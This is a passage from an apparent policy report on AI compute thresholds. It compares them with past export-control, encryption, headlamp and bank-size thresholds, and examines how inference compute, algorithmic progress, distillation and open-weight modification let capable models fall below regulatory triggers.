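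The U.S. Commerce Department didn't replace the formula until April 2006, after the other countries in an export-control agreement had accepted a new one. The department's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) maintained that the old formula had worked well for more than a decade. But by the end, the formula overrated machines built from ordinary processors, and experts couldn't always agree on a computer's score.

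The new formula multiplied each processor's speed by 0.9 if it was a vector processor, a specialised type used in some supercomputers, and by 0.3 otherwise. The limit became 0.75 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations a second). GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they chose that figure. The new limit exempted 28 of the 29 computers that the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to analyse every military use.

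The new formula also left the clustering problem largely unsolved. A supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary processors and a specially designed network scored about 1.6 weighted teraflops and needed a licence. But a buyer could put 1,024 processors of the same speed into 256 servers and connect them with standard cables, and the cluster would score 0.006, the same as one server. The special network made the supercomputer better at some tasks, and the government had little hope of controlling ordinary servers. Still, the formula didn't prevent a workaround that GAO had described six years earlier.

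### Encryption keys

The United States also restricted exports of encryption software based on the length of its key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys are harder to guess. From 1992, companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys. Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

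In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit encryption key in eight days with borrowed computers. In early 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours. The US government had just begun to allow 56-bit exports, but only by companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a 56-bit key in under three days.

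In January 2000, the government abandoned key-length limits for most products on general sale, but the old limits kept causing harm. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption once made for export, which let attackers read supposedly secure traffic. An outdated compute threshold should do less damage, because it imposes duties on developers without requiring them to weaken their products.

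### Headlamps

American rules froze headlamp design for decades. From the 1940 model year, cars used a standard sealed lamp that combined the bulb, reflector and lens in one unit. The standard made sense at first, because any garage could stock the replacement and the sealed reflector didn't tarnish. Regulators later allowed a few more sizes and shapes, but they did not permit headlamps with replaceable bulbs until 1983, after Ford petitioned for the change. European drivers had already used them for years.

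The next delay involved adaptive beams, which use a camera to dim only the part of the light that would dazzle another driver. The federal standard was written for headlamps with separate high and low beams, so a partly dimmed high beam did not comply. Toyota petitioned for a change in 2013. The safety agency proposed one in 2018 and adopted it in February 2022, three months after Congress ordered it to act. The American test still differed from the European one, so carmakers couldn't simply switch on the systems they already sold in Europe.

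The headlamp rule was out of date because it contained an assumption about how headlamps work, not because of any single number. Officials had to write new tests before they could remove that assumption. A compute threshold contains a similar assumption, that a model's abilities come mainly from its training.

### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018, Congress raised the main threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, and in 2019 it adopted a lighter version of those rules for most of them. Supporters of the change thought the old threshold burdened regional banks whose failure would not threaten the financial system.

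Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The government considered the danger to other banks serious enough to protect even its uninsured depositors. A review led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, concluded that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets it could sell quickly. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which could have forced it to act sooner.

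Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors already knew about the bank's weaknesses and were slow to make it fix them. The Federal Reserve's stress tests assumed falling interest rates, but the bank lost money because rates rose. Depositors also withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next, far more than the liquidity rules were designed to cover. The higher threshold probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but nobody has shown that the old one would have prevented it.

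Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, faster than the rules allowed for. The Federal Reserve placed banks in categories by their average size over four quarters and then gave them time to adjust, so the bank would not have faced its first stress test under the new rules until 2024. An AI law that measures revenue or spending over past years could also reach a fast-growing developer late. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to count planned spending would reduce that delay.

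### How slow is American rulemaking?

Thomas McGarity, a law professor, gave the best-known account of ossification in a 1992 article in the Duke Law Journal. Courts had begun to demand detailed justifications for rules, while Congress and successive presidents had added reviews and cost studies. Agencies that had spent years defending a rule were reluctant to reopen it, so McGarity expected obsolete rules to stay in force. He also expected agencies to turn to informal guidance, which is quicker to issue but usually not binding.

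Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this theory in two studies and found little support for it. Their 2010 study covered rules from across the federal government between 1983 and 2006, and their 2012 study covered four decades of rules from the Interior Department. Agencies kept issuing many rules and usually finished them fairly quickly. Additional procedures did not consistently slow the agencies down.

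Richard Pierce, another law professor, objected that most of the Interior Department's rules were minor, while McGarity's theory mainly concerned expensive and controversial ones. GAO had found in 2009 that 16 rules it examined, most of them major, took about four years on average, and that one took nearly 14. A study of rules that agencies began also cannot measure how many others they never attempted. Both sides could be right if agencies handle routine changes quickly and contested ones slowly.

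Officials raised the export limits on computers several times in a few years, but export rules are exempt from many of the usual procedures, and most of the affected companies wanted the increases. Lowering an AI threshold, or changing one that triggers a licence requirement, would probably be slower, closer to the rules that take four years. A threshold should be easier to revise when the duties attached to it are light.

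### How quickly a compute threshold falls behind

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it grows four- to fivefold a year, it rises 16- to 25-fold relative to a fixed threshold in two years, and 256- to 625-fold in four years, the average length of the rulemakings GAO studied. The computer export limit took six years to rise 27-fold, while frontier training compute grows that much in a little over two years.

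The growth rate may have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts today's leading models at roughly 10^27. Those figures imply growth of slightly less than threefold a year. Even at a threefold rate, a fixed threshold falls behind by a further factor of nine every two years. Both estimates are rough, and companies rarely publish their totals, so an official can't be sure how far a threshold has fallen behind.

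The number of covered models grows too. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. Many of the compute figures behind these counts are guesses based on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

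Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It starts with the expected size of the largest training run, then uses the historical pattern to estimate how many other models will come close to that size. The results depend heavily on investment.

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
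|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off after current projects | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

These counts could be too low for a regulator's purposes because they leave out models that developers keep secret and treat a model and its later versions as one. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated each substantially changed version as a new model would cover more models.

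The forecast also implies that, if past trends continue, a threshold that officials kept at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover about 11 notable models released in 2030. That is close to the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues wanted the EU threshold to identify. Revising the threshold this way suits a law meant to cover only the leading models. If the law has a wider aim, raising the threshold could release dangerous models from it, and this becomes more likely as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

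### The dispute over 10^25

Lawmakers in the United States are already arguing about whether 10^25 is too low. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. Sacks attacked it in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

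Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Both criticisms could be right, because a bill can cover too many developers and still require too little of them. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws. Sacks was still objecting to the compute threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals; Anthropic would share that advantage.

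The threshold didn't cover most of Silicon Valley in 2025. Epoch AI's 33 models came from 12 developers, including Google, Meta, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train one of this size. But Sacks was predicting what would happen later, and training costs are falling. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year. At that rate, Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations would fall to about $3 million by 2026, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

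Sacks's comparison with the leading models shows that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, but it doesn't show that models between 10^25 and 10^27 are safe. Anthropic would need to explain what danger begins at 10^25, a justification that Hooker found missing from earlier thresholds. A revenue or spending requirement could address much of Sacks's objection about small companies without raising the compute threshold.

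### Who can revise the AI thresholds

Among the regimes with a compute threshold in force, the EU has the strongest power to revise it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission could therefore change the threshold in well under a year once it had decided on a new number.

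The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to change the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation still gave the EU threshold as 10^25 in August 2026, although Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 the year before. If frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since the Act entered into force in August 2024, the threshold would now need to be between about 2.5 × 10^26 and 4.5 × 10^26 to keep the same position relative to the leading models, so even the recommended increase would have been too small. The Commission may feel less urgency because developers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but officials need time to assess each rebuttal.

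California has no comparable shortcut. The state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer need updating (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). The first report is due in January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a bill. If it did so in 2027, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028, by which time frontier training compute could have grown another four- or fivefold.

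California's revenue requirement makes this delay less harmful, because a small developer whose model crosses 10^26 will mainly have to publish a transparency report. If California updated its definition, companies would no longer face the same one in all three states until New York and Illinois amended their own laws to match.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise thresholds but not lower them. This would work well if the only problem were a growing number of harmless models, but it would leave the regulator unable to respond if developers learned to build dangerous models with less training compute.

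Replacing training compute would be harder, as replacing MTOPS was. The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold, so it could begin to rely on a better measure before legislators removed the old one. California would need a new statute to switch measures, though legislators could at least learn from the yearly reports when training compute had stopped being useful.

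## How each trigger handles models that rely on heavy inference compute

Compute thresholds leave out the computation a model uses to answer, although a reasoning model can solve harder problems by using more of it.

### How extra computation improves an answer

A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16 operations, or 100 times as many.

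A user can also ask for many answers and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 65% after ten independent attempts and more than 99% after 50. A correct answer helps only if someone can identify it. Otherwise, the user may have to take the most common answer, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows why that method stops helping. On questions with two possible answers, the most common answer over many attempts is almost always right if the model is right 60% of the time, but almost always wrong if the model is right 40% of the time.

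Several models can also be combined to divide up a task or correct one another's drafts. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes a combination of small, openly available models that outperformed frontier models, although each small model was trained with less than 10^26 operations. Fenwick finds it unclear how current thresholds would treat such a combination.

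In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects the largest gains from inference compute on tasks with answers that can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Hacking can often be checked this way, because an attacker can test attack code on a practice machine. Instructions for making a pathogen are much harder to check.

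The gains from more inference often level off after a few tenfold increases. Longer reasoning can't supply a skill that the model never learned, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' analysis suggests that extra reasoning doesn't help much with tasks requiring complex skills unless the base model is already capable. But developers keep finding ways to use more inference before the gains run out. According to Ord, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

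### What changed with o1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used to answer.

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind later compared o1 at its high reasoning setting with GPT-4o, which they believe was its base model. o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. They estimate that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. A training-compute threshold would therefore have treated the two models as almost the same size.

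Because o1 had both extra training and longer reasoning, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, which used o3, may have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while technically staying below that threshold.

### Inference used to produce training data

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, when a model answers a user, from inference during training. A developer can have a model reason at length about thousands of problems, keep the best answers and train the next model to produce them with less reasoning. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model.

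DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by searching through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network would choose alone, then training the network to imitate them. It repeated this over 29 million games. The final network reached a rating of 3,055 without search, which is professional level, and 5,185 with search. Training had given the network much of the benefit of the earlier searches, but searching during a game still made its play much stronger.

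Inference during training can count toward a compute threshold. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, count it when a developer generates private training data. The amounts can be large. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model in which inference took about four times as much compute as training. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 operations on post-training for Grok 4, enough to bring the model to the American threshold without counting its pre-training. Yet Ord sees little sign that this greatly improved the model, so even a correct count of operations may not measure ability well.

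Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That rate couldn't last long. If reasoning training started with a tenth as much compute as pre-training, it would match pre-training within five months, and the developer's supply of chips would soon limit further growth.

Ord's larger worry is that a company could repeat this process in private. He reads the EU threshold as requiring oversight only once the developer places the model on the European market. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions to legal duties for AI systems used inside a company, but Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how those duties apply to inference.

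### What developers spent on compute in 2026

The public figures for 2026 show heavy spending on compute but don't separate training from running models for customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

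Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, most research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training run. A law that counts only that run therefore leaves out most of the compute used for research and all of the compute used to serve customers.

Older figures suggest that inference was already the larger share before reasoning models existed. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite reports that it accounted for 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 and 65% of the energy for a Meta language model in 2022. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers know their own inference share, so a regulator could learn it by adding one line to the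 reports they already file.

### A worked example

Ord reports that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. The ratio comes from a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Villalobos and Atkinson, published before o1, so it is only a rough guide to current models. If it holds for two successive tenfold increases, 100 times more inference could match 9 to 100 times more pre-training.

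Take a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and run with 100 times the usual inference:

Low estimate: 3 × 10^25 × 9 = 2.7 × 10^26

High estimate: 3 × 10^25 × 100 = 3 × 10^27

The model would perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 operations, and even the low estimate exceeds California's threshold of 10^26. But however long it reasoned, it would legally remain above Europe's threshold and below California's.

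Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. That model would also fall below the European threshold. This example requires four tenfold increases in inference, so it is more likely to reach the point where the gains level off.

### Lowering the compute threshold

California could lower its threshold to cover models that rely on heavy inference. By Ord's ratio, a model that needs 100 times the usual inference to match an ordinary model trained with 10^26 operations would itself have been trained with between 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25. California would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 to be sure of covering such models. That much training compute costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, so the law would reach many small companies and some universities.

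Erben and colleagues would leave inference at deployment out of the threshold because users, rather than the developer, decide how much of it to use. This argument is good when applied to an open-weight model that users run on their own machines. It is weaker for a model like o1, because the developer trained it to reason at length, runs it on its own servers and caps how much inference customers can use.

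Ord doesn't think governments should necessarily abandon compute thresholds. Models with the most training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. The models it misses are more likely to be slightly less capable than the leading ones and dangerous only at expensive inference settings.

### How much inference a capability test should use

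A capability trigger could cover the example model only if testers allowed it enough inference compute. Ord recommends assuming a large inference budget, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference into account.

A reasonable starting point for a test's inference budget is what an attacker would pay. If a criminal gang would spend $10,000 on finding a way into a hospital's network, a test that allows $10 per task reveals little about the danger. The budget should also account for falling prices. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% over 18 months. If that continued, an attempt that costs $100,000 today would cost $10,000 in a year and a half. Testers who want their result to hold for that long should allow about ten times what attackers can spend now.

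Testing 200 tasks at $100,000 each would cost $20 million. To save money, testers could run the whole set at low budgets and only a few tasks at the highest. Accuracy often rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. If a model solves 20% of the tasks at $10 each, 35% at $100 and 50% at $1,000, a reasonable forecast for $10,000 is 65%. The few expensive tests would help show whether the gains had levelled off before that budget.

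The scoring rule also matters, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that breaks into a practice system in 1% of its attempts looks harmless on average, but it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. When an attacker could easily recognise a working answer, testers should count the model as successful if any permitted attempt works.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cap the inference available to each customer and test the model up to that cap. Nobody can cap inference on an open-weight model after release, so its test needs a larger safety margin. Ord points out that heavy inference makes stolen or open weights less useful to someone who wants to run a model at scale, because they still have to pay for the inference. But an attacker with only a few important tasks can afford to spend heavily on each, which makes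 more models dangerous in that attacker's hands.

### Spending, revenue and user numbers

The leading developers easily meet every proposed size trigger. Anthropic's six-month revenue was more than 30 times California's annual threshold. Smaller companies are harder to cover. Ord expects heavy inference to move costs from building a model to running it, which may let smaller developers compete.

Suppose a company spends $300 million a year developing a model, and its customers pay for long reasoning. Its spending is below both the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute and the average of about $333 million a year in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. But at the most expensive settings, its model might perform like a larger competitor's.

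Adding the cost of serving customers would put this company above the threshold, but it would also cover hosting companies that run other people's models without developing their own. A better rule would count inference used for research, such as generating training data or running experiments with AI agents, and exclude inference sold to customers. A trigger based on research spending can already cover that work, including experiments that would be missed by counting only the final training run. Ord thinks the risk of secret progress inside companies strengthens the case for this kind of entity-based regulation.

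A service's user numbers can fall when it uses more inference to make its answers more powerful. If chips can serve 50 million people a month with ordinary answers, the same chips can serve only 500,000 who each receive 100 times as much inference. The service could therefore drop from above the DSA's threshold of 45 million users to far below it. Higher prices also limit how many people will use these models. Ord reports that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the versions that used the most inference.

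### What a risk plan can add

A management-system mandate can cover heavy inference use without a new threshold. A developer's plan could state the largest inference budget the developer has tested and require new tests before customers get more. A developer that had tested a model with 50,000 tokens of reasoning per task would have to repeat the tests before offering five million.

California's reporting duty for substantially modified models may not cover an increase in a model's inference limit, because the increase doesn't change the model's parameters. A short amendment could make a large increase count as a modification.

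However, California wouldn't require a plan if the example model were its developer's largest. A plan also can't limit how outsiders run an open-weight model.

### Adding inference to the threshold

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose replacing training compute with a score that includes both kinds of compute:

Score = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights that someone has to choose. The paper calls the measure imperfect but says that leaving out inference would lead policymakers to underestimate models.

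Suppose C_inf is the compute used for one answer. With base-10 logarithms, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a tenfold increase in inference compute counts the same as about a 3.2-fold increase in training compute, which is near the low end of Ord's range. A regulator could set the threshold at 33, the score of a model trained with 10^26 operations when it gives an ordinary answer.

| Model and use | Training compute | Inference for one answer | Score |
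|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, ordinary answer | 3 × 10^25 | 10^14 | 32.5 |
| Example model, 100 times more inference | 3 × 10^25 | 10^16 | 33.5 |
| Larger model, ordinary answer | 10^26 | 10^14 | 33.0 |
| Small model, a million times more inference | 10^23 | 10^20 | 33.0 |

The score covers the example model only when it reasons at length, so the model would be covered for one question and exempt for the next. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, makes this objection to counting inference at deployment. The formula also ignores the point at which gains level off, so it gives the small model the same score as one trained with 1,000 times more compute. The weights need evidence too. With b = 1, inference would count twice as much, and a regulator can't determine the right value from Ord's range.

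Counting all the inference a model ever performs would avoid the change in status from one question to the next, but the total would mostly measure the model's popularity. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, serving 10^15 tokens takes 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold. A billion people could use that many tokens in a year by asking five or six ordinary questions a day. A small group that used 10^12 tokens to plan an attack would use only 2 × 10^23 operations, too few to trigger the law. The total also grows over time, so a model might cross the threshold months after release without having changed.

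Some proposals for international agreements would limit computing capacity instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, three of which include limits on processing speed, the number of operations chips can perform per second. One would begin licensing or monitoring at 16 H100 chips, and another at 10^18 operations per second, about 1,000 H100s. A speed limit can apply to both training and inference. But the same chips might serve a harmless chatbot or run one dangerous task, and Ord notes that developers can spread inference across many locations more easily than training.

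Cloud companies could watch for unusual use of inference compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) includes inference compute among the inputs that regulators should monitor. Identifying the customer is harder for inference than for a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months, because inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, often from other software. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 already have commercial technology behind them, but none of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own models.

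Ord's own proposal uses two training thresholds. The law would cover every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and any model above about 10^24 whose developer had trained it further to benefit from heavy inference. The example model would be covered, and its status wouldn't depend on what a customer asked. However, reasoning training has become common, so the lower figure could become the real threshold for many new models. The additional training can also be very cheap, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out, so an outsider could add it to an open-weight model after release. Ord concedes that the proposal would make the law more complicated and its boundary less clear. The proposal would be too broad a trigger for a licence, but it could reasonably decide which developers must run one set of tests with a large inference budget.

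## How each trigger handles cheaply trained models

A developer can also save on training itself by using better algorithms, training on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), or modifying an open-weight model that another company paid to train. Epoch AI lists similar options for laboratories with few chips, including copying richer rivals' methods. A regulator can account for better algorithms by lowering a compute threshold, but for distillation and modification it must also decide whose computation to count.

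### Better algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve. It used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which the Chinese company had released a year earlier.

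If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. When g is 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
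| 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Chips also get cheaper. With the 49% yearly gain in computing power per dollar that Epoch AI found, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost about $3 million after 2.1 years.

Researchers disagree about how much these gains depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and found that these innovations explained only a small part of the improvement Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which saves more computation as models get larger. Efficiency for small models had therefore improved much more slowly than people assumed.

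If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a university shouldn't expect its small models to become three times as efficient every year. Training runs of 10^24 or 10^25 operations are large enough to benefit from such innovations, so the finding is less reassuring about them. It also gives a reason to doubt that the past rate will continue, because developers can switch to the transformer only once.

### Distillation

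In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher model gives to each possible next word. These probabilities contain more information than ordinary text because they also show which words would have been reasonable besides the one the author chose. Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's full probabilities, so they train their models on the text it writes.

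An Epoch AI article written with Google DeepMind staff gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was a small language model from 2019, so the exact savings may not apply to current systems.

Training the teacher, generating examples with it and training the student all contribute to the finished student model. Suppose a company trains a student with 5 × 10^24 operations on a trillion tokens from a teacher that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating those tokens takes another 4 × 10^23 operations, which brings the total to 5.4 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and the law counted them, the total would be about 38 times higher and above every general compute threshold now in force.

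Casper and colleagues propose counting the compute used to train the teacher, which the European Commission leaves out. Their approach reflects where the student's ability came from, but an outsider who buys answers from a closed model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it. Regulators would also struggle to detect unreported distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify that developers weren't using distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

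American companies often accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement mainly to its own architecture, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 argues that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, supports this explanation because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. That isn't conclusive, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to K3's performance but explains nowhere near all of it.

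Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, also used distillation, generating early training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Modifying an open-weight model

A company that starts from an open-weight model avoids the cost of pre-training. Fortune reported that Cursor, an American start-up, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2.

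Further training can make a model much more capable. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its V3 base model to make R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, the score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. V3 was already strong, so someone modifying a weak model couldn't expect the same gain.

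Moonshot AI did something similar with its own model, K3. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training.

### How much compute the cheap models used

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates training compute for some of the models.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities score |
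|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, although xAI may have used 86 times as much compute. On these estimates, Grok 4 is above every general threshold and K2.5 is below all of them.

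Better algorithms can't explain an 86-fold difference between models released six months apart. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, Moonshot may have gained from stronger models' outputs, or the estimate for Grok 4 may be wrong. Epoch AI's method leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data, so it could understate the total for any of these models. The scores have margins of error of several points, so small differences between them mean little.

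DeepSeek has since released its V4 series. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens or chip-hours it used for K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from a Chinese financial news site. The article does say that K3 uses about 104.2 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters for each token, which is enough for a rough calculation. Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used the same number for K3:

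6 × (1.042 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

K3 would cross the EU threshold if it was trained on more than 16 trillion tokens, but it would need 160 trillion to cross the American ones. The additional training for K3.1 Pro also counts, but it would have to use more than four times as much compute as K3's pre-training to bring the total to 10^26. K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the American ones.

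### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

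Other measures give longer lags:

| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity score, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks in an earlier comparison | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks in the same comparison | 8 to 10 months |

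The last two figures come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks. The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate how capable open-weight models are, perhaps because developers train their models for those tests. The cybersecurity figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry published it before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, so the lag may have shortened since.

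All of these figures measure past lags. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the time a follower will need to reach today's best model, which is harder to estimate. If a follower takes nine months to reach the level that a leader reached three months ago, its next gap will be longer than the current one.

### Removing a dangerous skill before release

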